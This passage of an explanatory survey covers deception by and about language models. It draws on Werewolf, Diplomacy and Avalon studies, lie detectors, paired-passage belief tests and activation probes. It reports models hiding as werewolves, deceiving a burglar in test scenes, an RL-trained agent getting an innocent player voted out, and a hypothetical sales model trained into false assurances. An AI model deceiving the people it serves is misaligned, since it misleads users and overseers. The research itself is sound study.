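Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured this effect in language models. They had models play 200 seven-player games and picked out 1,224 messages in which one player accused another or voiced a suspicion. They put a model in the position of a surviving villager just before each message and asked how much it suspected the two players. They then showed it the message and asked how its suspicions had changed, on a scale from −3 to 3. The table gives the average change in suspicion of the accused player when the accuser was a werewolf.

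| Listener's earlier view of the accuser | 40 open-weight configurations | Six frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.96 | +0.81 |
| Neutral | +0.53 | +0.05 |
| Distrusted | +0.14 | −0.62 |

The frontier models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, treated an accusation from someone they distrusted as evidence in the accused player's favour, while the open-weight models still moved slightly towards believing the accusation. Both groups readily believed a werewolf they had come to trust. Accusations from a trusted werewolf shifted the frontier models more than those from a trusted villager, which shifted them by only 0.63.

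So predicting how a listener will reply to P requires knowing how much that listener trusted her beforehand. These numbers come from models, and human villagers may be more or less gullible. Yang and colleagues also reminded each model of its earlier answer before asking about the change, which may have anchored the model to that answer.

A werewolf can also use one statement to deceive the villagers and inform a partner. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang et al., 2025) gives an example from a televised game in which a werewolf could end the day by revealing himself. A werewolf pretending to be the guard argued that if he were guilty, his partner would already have revealed himself and they would have killed player 11. Since this hadn't happened, he said, he must be the real guard. While denying his guilt to the villagers, he was also instructing his partner to carry out this plan. The partner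 then revealed himself, which a predictor would not have expected if it considered only how the villagers would interpret the speech. It would also need to take into account that the two players know they are both werewolves, which changes what the words mean between them.

### Lies that the liars marked themselves

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a country on a map of Europe. They negotiate with one another in private, then reveal their orders all at once. Nobody has a hidden role, and many of the lies concern what a player is about to do.

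In 2020, Denis Peskoff and colleagues published a collection of 17,289 messages from twelve games. Senders marked whether each message was meant to be true, and receivers marked whether it seemed true to them. The collection therefore records the deceiver's intention and the victim's belief separately, which almost no ordinary text does. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 lies in the collection, about 5% of the messages. Receivers noticed only about a fifth of the lies, and three quarters of the messages they suspected of being lies were honest.

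Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to do better by working out what each proposed deal was worth. They used the value estimates of Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to calculate three quantities:

- bait = u_v(follow, keep) − u_v(own plan, keep)
- switch = u_v(follow, keep) − u_v(follow, betray)
- edge = u_d(follow, betray) − u_d(own plan, betray)

Here u_v and u_d are the victim's and the deceiver's expected future rewards. Each bracket lists the victim's action first and the deceiver's second. Bait is what the victim gains by accepting an offer that the other player honours. Switch is what the victim loses if the other player breaks the promise. Edge is what the deceiver gains when the victim goes along with the deal. In one example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia but could attack Trieste instead. The bait is 0.054, the switch 0.102 and the edge 0.011,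 so the offer looks mildly attractive to Italy, but Italy would lose more than it hoped to gain if Austria were lying.

A classifier received these three values along with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages that included 80 lies, it flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged almost half of the messages, and fewer than a tenth of those were lies, even though it was given the board and the orders Cicero predicted.

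The classifier still missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no explicit proposal it could evaluate. A flag raises the probability of a lie from 8% to 95%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 6%. The calculation can find a motive for deceiving someone, but players don't always act on it. In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its promise.

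### Role labels and lie labels

Most collections of game transcripts record which side each player was on, but not which statements were lies. Researchers often treat everything said by a player on the hidden side as deceptive. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) labels its Mafia training data this way, and notes that a widely used combined dataset does the same with the Mafiascum collection of human Mafia games. This method counts a werewolf's "Good morning" as a lie and a villager's false claim to be the seer as the truth.

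In Avalon, good players sometimes have to deceive too. One of them, Merlin, knows who is evil, but his side loses if the evil players identify him. He has to steer his teammates towards the truth while appearing not to know it. He intends the evil players to believe that he is ignorant, so he has a second-order intention just as they do.

Clay and colleagues tested whether models could identify individual lies in 20 human Avalon games with 2,384 messages, 82% of them truthful. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, each message either alone or with everything said before it in the game. The earlier conversation raised its accuracy from 38% to 70%, still below the 82% it would have scored by calling every message truthful. Balanced accuracy, which gives truths and lies equal weight, rose only from 0.520 to 0.525, and guessing would give 0.5. The history mainly made the model answer "true"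 more often. The researchers also had trouble labelling the messages.

A few collections record more of what the players were thinking. *InMind* (2025) contains 30 human Avalon sessions with 160 round-by-round strategy notes and 30 reflections written after the games. Song and colleagues collected more than 80 televised Werewolf games, each followed by a host's explanation of the players' bluffs and motives. Other collections contain no human play. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), for example, studies Werewolf speeches that language models wrote in Chinese. A predictor trained on such text would learn how models lie, which may differ from how people lie.

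### Deceiving, detecting and predicting

A model can be good at hiding as a werewolf without being good at finding one, and neither skill guarantees that it can predict what a human player will say. Win rates combine these abilities, and a player may also win because of good teammates.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) tried to measure deceiving on its own. They had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia and compared them with 28 human games from a collection that other researchers had built by recruiting 460 people online. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo each transcript up to the end of a given day, with the revealed roles removed, and had it name two players as the mafia. It got at least one right in 52% of the transcripts of model games and 59% of the human ones, compared with about 38% and 40% for random guessing.

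Kao and colleagues conclude that the models hid better than people did. But the gap is small, and several transcripts came from each game. The gap reversed on the fourth day, with 78% for the models and 63% for people, although only 17 games lasted that long. The models' messages also averaged 110 words, compared with six for the humans', so the detector may have been responding to something other than how well the players lied.

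Liars may do better when they attract less attention. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to rank models from persuasive to accommodating, then assigned them roles in Werewolf. The werewolves won 45% of games in the two arrangements where accommodating models played them, and 10% in the two where persuasive models did. Each arrangement had only 20 games, and the models differ in many other ways, but it is plausible that a werewolf who leads the discussion gives the other players more to examine than one who agrees with them. If so, a predictor that treats pushiness as a sign of deception would tend to miss accommodating werewolves.

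Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, whose poker contest came up earlier, also ran 31,472 eight-player Werewolf games with ten models and estimated how much each model contributed in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash came out ahead both as werewolves and as villagers. Gemini 3 Pro had lost money overall in poker, so bluffing with cards and deceiving in conversation seem to require different abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their teams when they played the seer. The seer has to convince others of something it knows to be true without becoming the werewolves' next target, which takes almost as much thought about other minds as lying does.

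Detecting is easier to score because the game assigns the roles. As *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) points out, this lets researchers measure exactly how often a detector is right. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) compared models with people on 51 human Werewolf matches, using 484 votes and 5,130 judgments about players' identities. Models trained on expert play identified each player's side better than the humans did.

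In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to reason about the deceiver's intention. They used language models to write 250 games of a simplified Avalon, along with notes from the viewpoint of one good player. The notes cover how suspicious each of the other players seems, what they believe and, for the strongest suspects, what they are trying to make others believe. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games. The best version of the trained model named exactly the two evil players in 18 of the remaining 25 games, compared with 18 for Claude Opus 5.5, 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

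The same version did much worse on the 20 human Avalon games that Clay and colleagues used. It named exactly the two evil players in seven of them, while the untrained model did so in four or eight, depending on the prompt. Training did improve its round-by-round judgments, raising its F1 score from 0.43 to 0.58 with the same prompt. The result may be weaker because the tactics in the generated games depended on the speaker's role. The most skilled evil players, for example, used only tactics that the researchers classed as opportunistic or adversarial. The detector could have learned these as surface cues, and human players don't follow such a scheme. The experiments varied the rewards and the tactic labels but not the notes about beliefs, so it is hard to say how much those notes helped.

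Players on either side of a social deduction game can do well by copying whoever sounds trustworthy, which doesn't require a model of what anybody believes. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which villagers trained by reinforcement learning repeated their seer's speech almost word for word, voted together and eliminated a werewolf. In a related game called Chameleon, the same model played the hidden player, copied an innocent player's clue and accusation, and got another innocent player voted out.

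Few studies test whether models can predict human play. Song and colleagues come closest. They paused their televised games at decisive moments and asked models to choose, from several options, the line that the best player on the winning side had taken. They also compared the models' votes with that player's. About half of the models scored below 0.50 and were particularly weak at reasoning about deception and about what would have happened otherwise.

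Even this differs from predicting a transcript, because the right answers come from outstanding players on winning teams and the wrong ones are plausible mistakes that a language model invented. A model that chose one of those mistakes might be predicting what an average player would do.

### Learning from revealed roles

When a Werewolf player dies, the next line of the transcript usually states that player's role, and a predictor has to forecast this line like any other. Suppose the predictor relies on the villagers' reasoning and assigns a probability of 0.16 to player P being a werewolf. If her card shows that she was one, the predictor's loss is 2.6 bits. The loss would have been one bit if the predictor had used suspicious details in her earlier speeches to raise the probability to 0.5. Training on the revealed role therefore corrects how the predictor interprets everything P said before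 it.

A model that reads the same defence from hundreds of Werewolf players can learn how often it came from a werewolf, because the transcripts reveal the players' roles. Ordinary text seldom reveals who was lying, so a model can read thousands of car advertisements without learning which sellers lied.

Where the roles appear in a transcript also affects what a predictor can learn from it. When they are listed at the top, the predictor can learn how werewolves talk, which in the formula for hidden states is the probability of the words given the hidden state. When they are revealed only as players die, it has to learn to infer them from what the players say, which is the probability of the hidden state given the words. A predictor that has seen many transcripts of both kinds can combine the two when it reads a game in which nobody's role is known.

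What a model learns from the game transcript may not carry over to other settings. In the game, everyone knows that exactly two of the seven players are werewolves, and the werewolves don't choose their side. A car buyer doesn't know how many sellers are dishonest, and sellers choose whether to lie.

The revealed roles also don't show what the players believed. P's card shows that she was a werewolf when she voted against Q, but not whether she thought he would be voted out anyway or had misread the discussion. If the next vote is close, her vote will probably depend on which of these was true.

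## Testing whether a predictor tracks the beliefs involved

A predictor with a low log loss on Werewolf transcripts may have inferred what P thought the villagers believed, or it may just have learned which phrases werewolves use. To find out which, a tester can alter what one person in a text knows, keep everything else the same, and see which forecasts change.

### The paired-passage test

The test needs a short story in which two words compete to come next:

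> The kitchen has a fridge and a tin. Marta wants the last slice of cake for herself, so she puts it in the tin instead of the fridge and goes to her room. Her brother Leo is out, as she knows. An hour later he comes home and asks her where the cake is. Leo usually believes what Marta tells him. Marta says, "It's in the

A predictor that follows the story should favour "fridge". The tester can get two more predictions by extending the passage. If the tester adds Marta's answer, "It's in the fridge," and then "Leo opens the", the predictor's next word indicates where it predicts Leo will look. If the tester then writes that Leo opens the fridge, the predictor must predict whether he finds the cake.

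Each changed version alters one hidden state compared with the version in the second column:

| Version | Compare with | Marta says it's in the | Told "the fridge", Leo opens the | In the fridge, Leo finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | fridge | fridge | no cake |
| Their father moves the cake to the fridge, and nobody sees him | Original | fridge | fridge | the cake |
| Their father moves the cake to the fridge, and Marta sees him | Nobody sees him | tin | fridge | the cake |
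| Leo watches Marta hide the cake, and she doesn't notice | Original | fridge | tin | no cake |
| Marta mistakes a boy at the window for Leo and thinks he watched her | Original | tin | fridge | no cake |

In every pair, only one of the three forecasts should change. When their father moves the cake unseen, Marta still names the fridge and is accidentally right, like the prisoner in Sartre's story. When she sees him move it, she has to name the tin to mislead Leo. When Leo has secretly watched her, she still lies that the cake is in the fridge, but he goes to the tin. In the last version, Marta believes that naming the fridge would give her away, so she is more likely to admit that the cake is in the tin and protect it some other way, perhaps by claiming that their father is saving it.

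The tester can measure each change as a shift in the log odds, log₂(P(fridge)/P(tin)). A predictor that gives "fridge" 0.8 and "tin" 0.1 has log odds of 3 bits. If it swaps the two probabilities once Marta has seen her father move the cake, the log odds shift by 6 bits. Where the answer should stay the same, the shift should be close to zero. Forecasts vary a little with the wording, so the tester should reword the original several times without changing what anyone knows, and count only shifts larger than those the rewording causes. If a model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can sample many continuations and count how often each word appears.

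Simple rules look better than they are when tested on single passages. A predictor that always predicts "fridge" gets seven of the ten forecasts about Marta and Leo right, but its forecast never changes. Another predictor might use the rule that liars name the place where the object isn't. It gets Marta's line right in three of the five versions, but it is right about whether her line should change only in the pair where Leo watches her.

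The tester also has to vary the order of the places and which one holds the cake. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked models about a character who had seen only one of two people paint a cup. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 87%. But its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter the character saw came first or last, because it was partly repeating the most recent colour.

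The last words of the passage matter too. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Both passages in a pair should therefore end the same way.

### What the common failures look like

Some predictors treat statements as true. If Marta falsely tells Leo that the cake is in the fridge, such a predictor predicts that he will find it there. It still predicts Leo's behaviour well, because he believes her, so its error shows only when he opens the door.

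A predictor may also mistakenly attribute to the victim knowledge that only the deceiver has. It then predicts that Leo will go to the tin both in the original story and in the version where he watched Marta. The prediction is right for the second version, but it should be different for the original.

Testers need a different question to show that a predictor treats Marta as a villain who lies about everything. Suppose Leo asks her when a film starts, and she wants to watch it with him. Telling the truth serves her goal, so a prediction that she will give the wrong time is based on her reputation rather than her goal. The tester can pair this question with a version in which she wants him to miss the film.

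In the remaining failure, the liar forgets her cover story. An hour later, their father asks Marta where the cake is. She has much more reason to say "the fridge" again if Leo is listening than if he has gone out. A predictor that no longer tracks what she told Leo will give the same forecast in both cases. Even when he is listening, the probability that she repeats the lie should be below 1, since only about half of the participants in Duran and Dale's experiment kept up an earlier lie.

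### Early results from 2023

In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Hagendorff tested ten models on scenes much like this one. A burglar asks which of two rooms contains an extremely expensive object, and the model, whose stated aim is to prevent the theft, has to recommend a room. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98% of the time and ChatGPT 90%, while older models performed at about chance. When the model had a misleading label to stick on one of two boxes, GPT-4 chose the deceptive option every time.

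A model could pass these tasks by always naming the place without the valuable object. Hagendorff also wrote versions in which a friend warns the deceiver that the burglar knows about the planned trick. The warning changes what the deceiver thinks the burglar knows, which reverses the sensible answer. GPT-4 was right at least 95% of the time on related questions about where someone who had received such a warning would look.

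The same year, Tomer Ullman found that small alterations to familiar false-belief stories made models fail. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, describes this as a sign that the models may have been matching surface patterns. The tester could make such an alteration here by putting the cake in a glass jar. Leo would see it and open the jar whatever Marta told him, but a model that recognised only the outline of the story would still predict that he would go to the fridge.

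### Newer models, and the gap between answering and acting

Trott and colleagues came closest to running the paired test on next-word probabilities. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, varying whether a character was present when someone moved an object. Of 41 openly available models, 14 responded to the change, all in the right direction. The best reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and even the largest models tested were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

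Larger models do better, at least on short stories. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where a character believed an object was, even when the model had information that the object was elsewhere. It showed no sign of attributing that information to the character. The older GPT-4o assigned that container 43% without information about the object's real location and about 77% with it.

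A predictor must predict how a character acts on a belief as well as answer questions about it. Stories rarely include a question about what Leo thinks, and usually continue with what he does, such as which door he opens. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests this by asking what a character knows, what the character will do, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. Several large models of the time were right about the character's knowledge more than 95% of the time but correctly judged the behaviour in only 10 to 25% of cases.

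Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test with smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what characters knew in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%. The model seems to have predicted that characters would act on facts it had just identified them as not knowing.

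Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%, so it could use this information but often failed to do so unprompted. Showing it a solved example from the same story raised that accuracy to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

Ackerman looked for the gap in deception itself, using a text game in which objects move between containers while players enter and leave a room. At the end, one player must name what is in a certain container and scores a point for a correct answer. The model can give up half a point to tell another player something true or false. Lying is worth the half point when an opponent believes the truth, but it achieves nothing when the opponent is already wrong.

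Six models named the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time without writing out any reasoning. In a separate comparison, also without written reasoning, models deceived opponents correctly only 14.8% of the time. Listing everyone's beliefs raised this to 28.6%, with a wide margin of error. It raised accuracy from 64.3% to 97.4% when models had to decide whether to correct a teammate's belief. So tracking beliefs was probably not the only obstacle to deceiving. Ackerman suggests that models may not take the extra steps needed to see that a lie would help.

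Models were much better at choosing when to lie when they reasoned in writing, although they also told some needless lies to opponents who were already mistaken. The newest versions from three companies lied less than their predecessors, possibly because of how the companies trained the models' character. A model that won't lie on its own turn might still correctly predict that Marta will, so third-person stories test prediction more fairly.

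The gap between answering and acting also depends on the model. Slater and colleagues gave models tasks in which they had to plant beliefs by moving people and objects, and wrote a set of questions to match each task. On 440 false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the questions in 81% of cases and achieved the goal in 48%. GPT-5 had almost no gap, passing the questions in 77% and achieving the goal in 80%, but these weren't always the same tasks. It achieved the goal after failing the questions in 74 tasks and did the reverse in 62.

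*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap among models that cooperate in a simulated house while each knows different things. None of the seven models completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about one another's knowledge. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because only the task score required three successes in a row. Still, Gemini Pro completed only 6.7% of single attempts. The researchers had built the hard tasks around current models' failures, and on the standard tasks the Gemini models acted better than they answered.

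Asking for a prediction can also improve a model's play even when the prediction is wrong. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Every model earned more when the researchers first asked it to predict the employer's choice. GPT-4.1 reached the human level and predicted better than chance, while GPT-5 matched people without being asked to predict. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, but its predictions were worse than chance, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a model has understood its opponent.

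Failure can be just as ambiguous, particularly in long stories. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) used a separate program to parse stories and track events, and models' scores rose substantially. Some errors that look like misunderstanding a character may therefore come from losing track of an object. In Marta's story, a tester can check this by asking where the cake is before asking about anyone's beliefs.

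### Shortcuts in the wording

A predictor might also do well because liars in its training data write differently from honest people. Psychologists have proposed many such surface cues. Liars supposedly use fewer first-person pronouns because they want to distance themselves from what they say. They are also said to use fewer words like "but" and "except", because drawing distinctions takes effort, and they may give fewer details of what they saw or heard.

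Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested these cues in German and English. Participants wrote arguments for statements and reported whether they believed them. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, even if the statement was true. Arguing for something can change a person's mind, so in two of the three collections participants reported their beliefs before and after writing.

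The usual cues had at most a negligible correlation with deception in these collections. In older English collections, some cues correlated weakly with deception, but they differed from one collection to another. Classifiers that did well on the older texts performed near chance on the new ones. Language models labeled most of the arguments truthful, apparently because they treated factual accuracy and personal opinions as signs of sincerity. When the researchers prompted them to reason step by step, they labeled too many arguments deceptive instead.

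The participants had little to lose and no victim who might respond, so cues could still exist in police interviews or in a con artist's letters. But a predictor that seems to have learned liars' habits from one collection of texts may have learned only how the collection was assembled. A good score on more texts from the same source wouldn't rule this out.

Paired passages make such cues less useful because almost all the wording is the same. Marta's style doesn't change when a boy appears at the window. But the altered sentence can also become a cue. A model might learn that "doesn't see" usually leads to a mistake, without working out who is mistaken or about what. The tester can write the same change in other ways, for example by having Leo asleep, at work or behind a closed door. If the forecast changes only when the text contains "doesn't see", the model is relying on the phrase.

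### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for the beliefs inside the model. A *probe* is a small classifier that they train on a model's activations. A typical probe calculates

P(statement is true) = σ(w · x + b)

where *x* is the list of activations, the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* used stories about people such as Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers trained one set of probes to classify whether a statement about the milk was true, and another to classify whether Noor believed it. Many parts of the model Mistral-7B carried information about whether the statement was true, but only a small group in its middle layers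 let probes classify Noor's belief with more than 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar readouts in a model that processes video.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that models' representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while their representations of the facts stay fairly stable. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes for truth may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. "The cake is in the fridge" is a likely sentence in Marta's story, so a tester has to check that a probe for Leo's belief isn't just detecting what the text will say next.

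An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may never use. An intervention tests whether the model uses it by changing the activations and observing the continuation, much as a paired passage changes one fact in the story.

In the experiments with Noor, pushing Mistral's activations in a random direction had almost no effect, and pushing them in the direction that the probe associated with Noor believing the statement didn't help. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* found another direction, which separated what she believed from what was true. Pushing along it raised the model's accuracy from 33% to 66% when Noor had a false belief. Accuracy fell from 95% to 85% when her belief was true, so the push may partly have biased the model toward treating characters as mistaken. The share of stories for which it got both versions right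 rose from 31% to 58%, which is better evidence that the direction mattered.

Steele and colleagues show how a probe alone can mislead. Their passages contain sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A probe on the activations at the colour word distinguished with perfect accuracy between colours from the sentence about Anna's belief and colours from the one about reality. But when Steele and colleagues found the part of those activations that controlled the answer and replaced it with the corresponding part from another passage, answers about reality changed almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. That part seemed to hold a colour without marking whether it was the one Anna believed or the real one.

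The model separated belief from reality later, at the words that asked for an answer. Replacing part of the activations there switched the answer from the real colour to the one Anna believed, or the other way round, without bringing in a colour from the other passage. Removing the part that selected Anna's belief lowered one model's accuracy on questions about her belief from 96% to zero. The removal matters because replacing activations can sometimes cause behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise produce.

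Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the process in more detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and neither knows what the other has done. The researchers ran Llama-3-70B on two such stories and copied activations from the second run into the first. In one example, the right answer was "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. Copying activations from the last layers made the model answer "tea", as expected. Copying them from the middle layers made it answer "beer", the other drink in the first story.

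The middle layers were evidently carrying a pointer to a drink's position in the story, and the model used it to look up the drink itself. When a story said that one character could see the other, the model also looked up what the observed character had done and added it to the observer's knowledge. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model uses a systematic method for these stories rather than loose word associations.

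These experiments change what a character believes about an object. To test for an intention to deceive, a researcher could take activations from the version in which Marta thinks Leo watched her and copy them into the original story. If the researcher has found the model's representation of what Marta thinks Leo knows, the model should give a lower probability to her saying "fridge", and its prediction for Leo should not change. If the model also starts predicting that Leo will open the tin, the researcher has probably changed its representation of what Leo himself knows.

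### Whether a predictor of deceivers is itself a deceiver

Representing an intention is different from having it. A detective can work out what a murderer intends without sharing the intention, and a novelist can write a convincing swindler without wanting to cheat anyone. Likewise, a predictor that gives "fridge" a probability of 0.8 is making a forecast about Marta.

Ward and colleagues' test for intention supports this distinction. They judge whether an agent intended an effect by considering whether it would have acted differently if the effect had already come about. A good predictor's forecast for Marta depends on what she thinks Leo believes, not on whether the person reading the forecast has a false belief about any cake.

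But people also use predictors to produce text. Suppose the car seller has a model write her replies, and it continues the conversation as a dishonest seller would. The buyer reads "It's fine" and believes it. He ends up with the same false belief he would have if she had typed the words herself, even though the model was only predicting.

If the seller wants the lie, the intention is hers. If a company leaves a model to negotiate on its own, perhaps nobody intended that particular sentence. The model could still be deceptive on the functional account. Suppose the company keeps training it on conversations that end in a sale, and false assurances help to sell cars. The model then keeps giving them because they mislead buyers. It is also no longer purely a predictor, because training now selects its words for their effect on the buyer.

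It is harder to tell whether such a model has an intention of its own. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that labelling a statement as deceptive requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and that current evidence often can't support those claims. In one of their examples, a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president. The model denied the breach, but also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene. When asked to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

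In another example, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. This time Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They suggest that the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case the false statement was sincere. Asking a model what it believes may not settle such cases, since a lying model would have reason to keep lying. Asking in a different context doesn't settle them either, because the model's beliefs may differ there.

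Smith and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the paired-passage test. Researchers should put the model in closely related situations, change what it has reason to believe, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They would test a dog like Ashley's the same way. If it keeps up the trick when its owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't considering what the owner believes. A model's written reasoning can also help when it contains a plan to deceive, but a model may deceive without writing the plan down.

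Some philosophers doubt that models have beliefs to lie about. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a false belief is defective as a belief, so representing something isn't enough to make a state a belief. Pretraining doesn't directly apply that standard, because log loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that an AI system should treat human statements as evidence about who said what and why, instead of as truths. Such a system would record that Marta *said* the cake was in the fridge, and explain her words by what she knew and wanted. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to the fridge and the tin, and a probability of 0.8 to Marta naming the wrong place. If she says "It's in the fridge", it should lower the probability that the cake is there to 0.2.

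The system can then give different answers to "What will Marta say?" and "Where is the cake?", and it needs its model of her as a deceiver to answer both. Its answer about the cake depends on how well it estimates her motive. If she had decided to share but the system still treated her as a deceiver, it would send Leo to the wrong place. A person who wanted to fool Leo could also ask the system only what Marta would say and pass that answer on to him.
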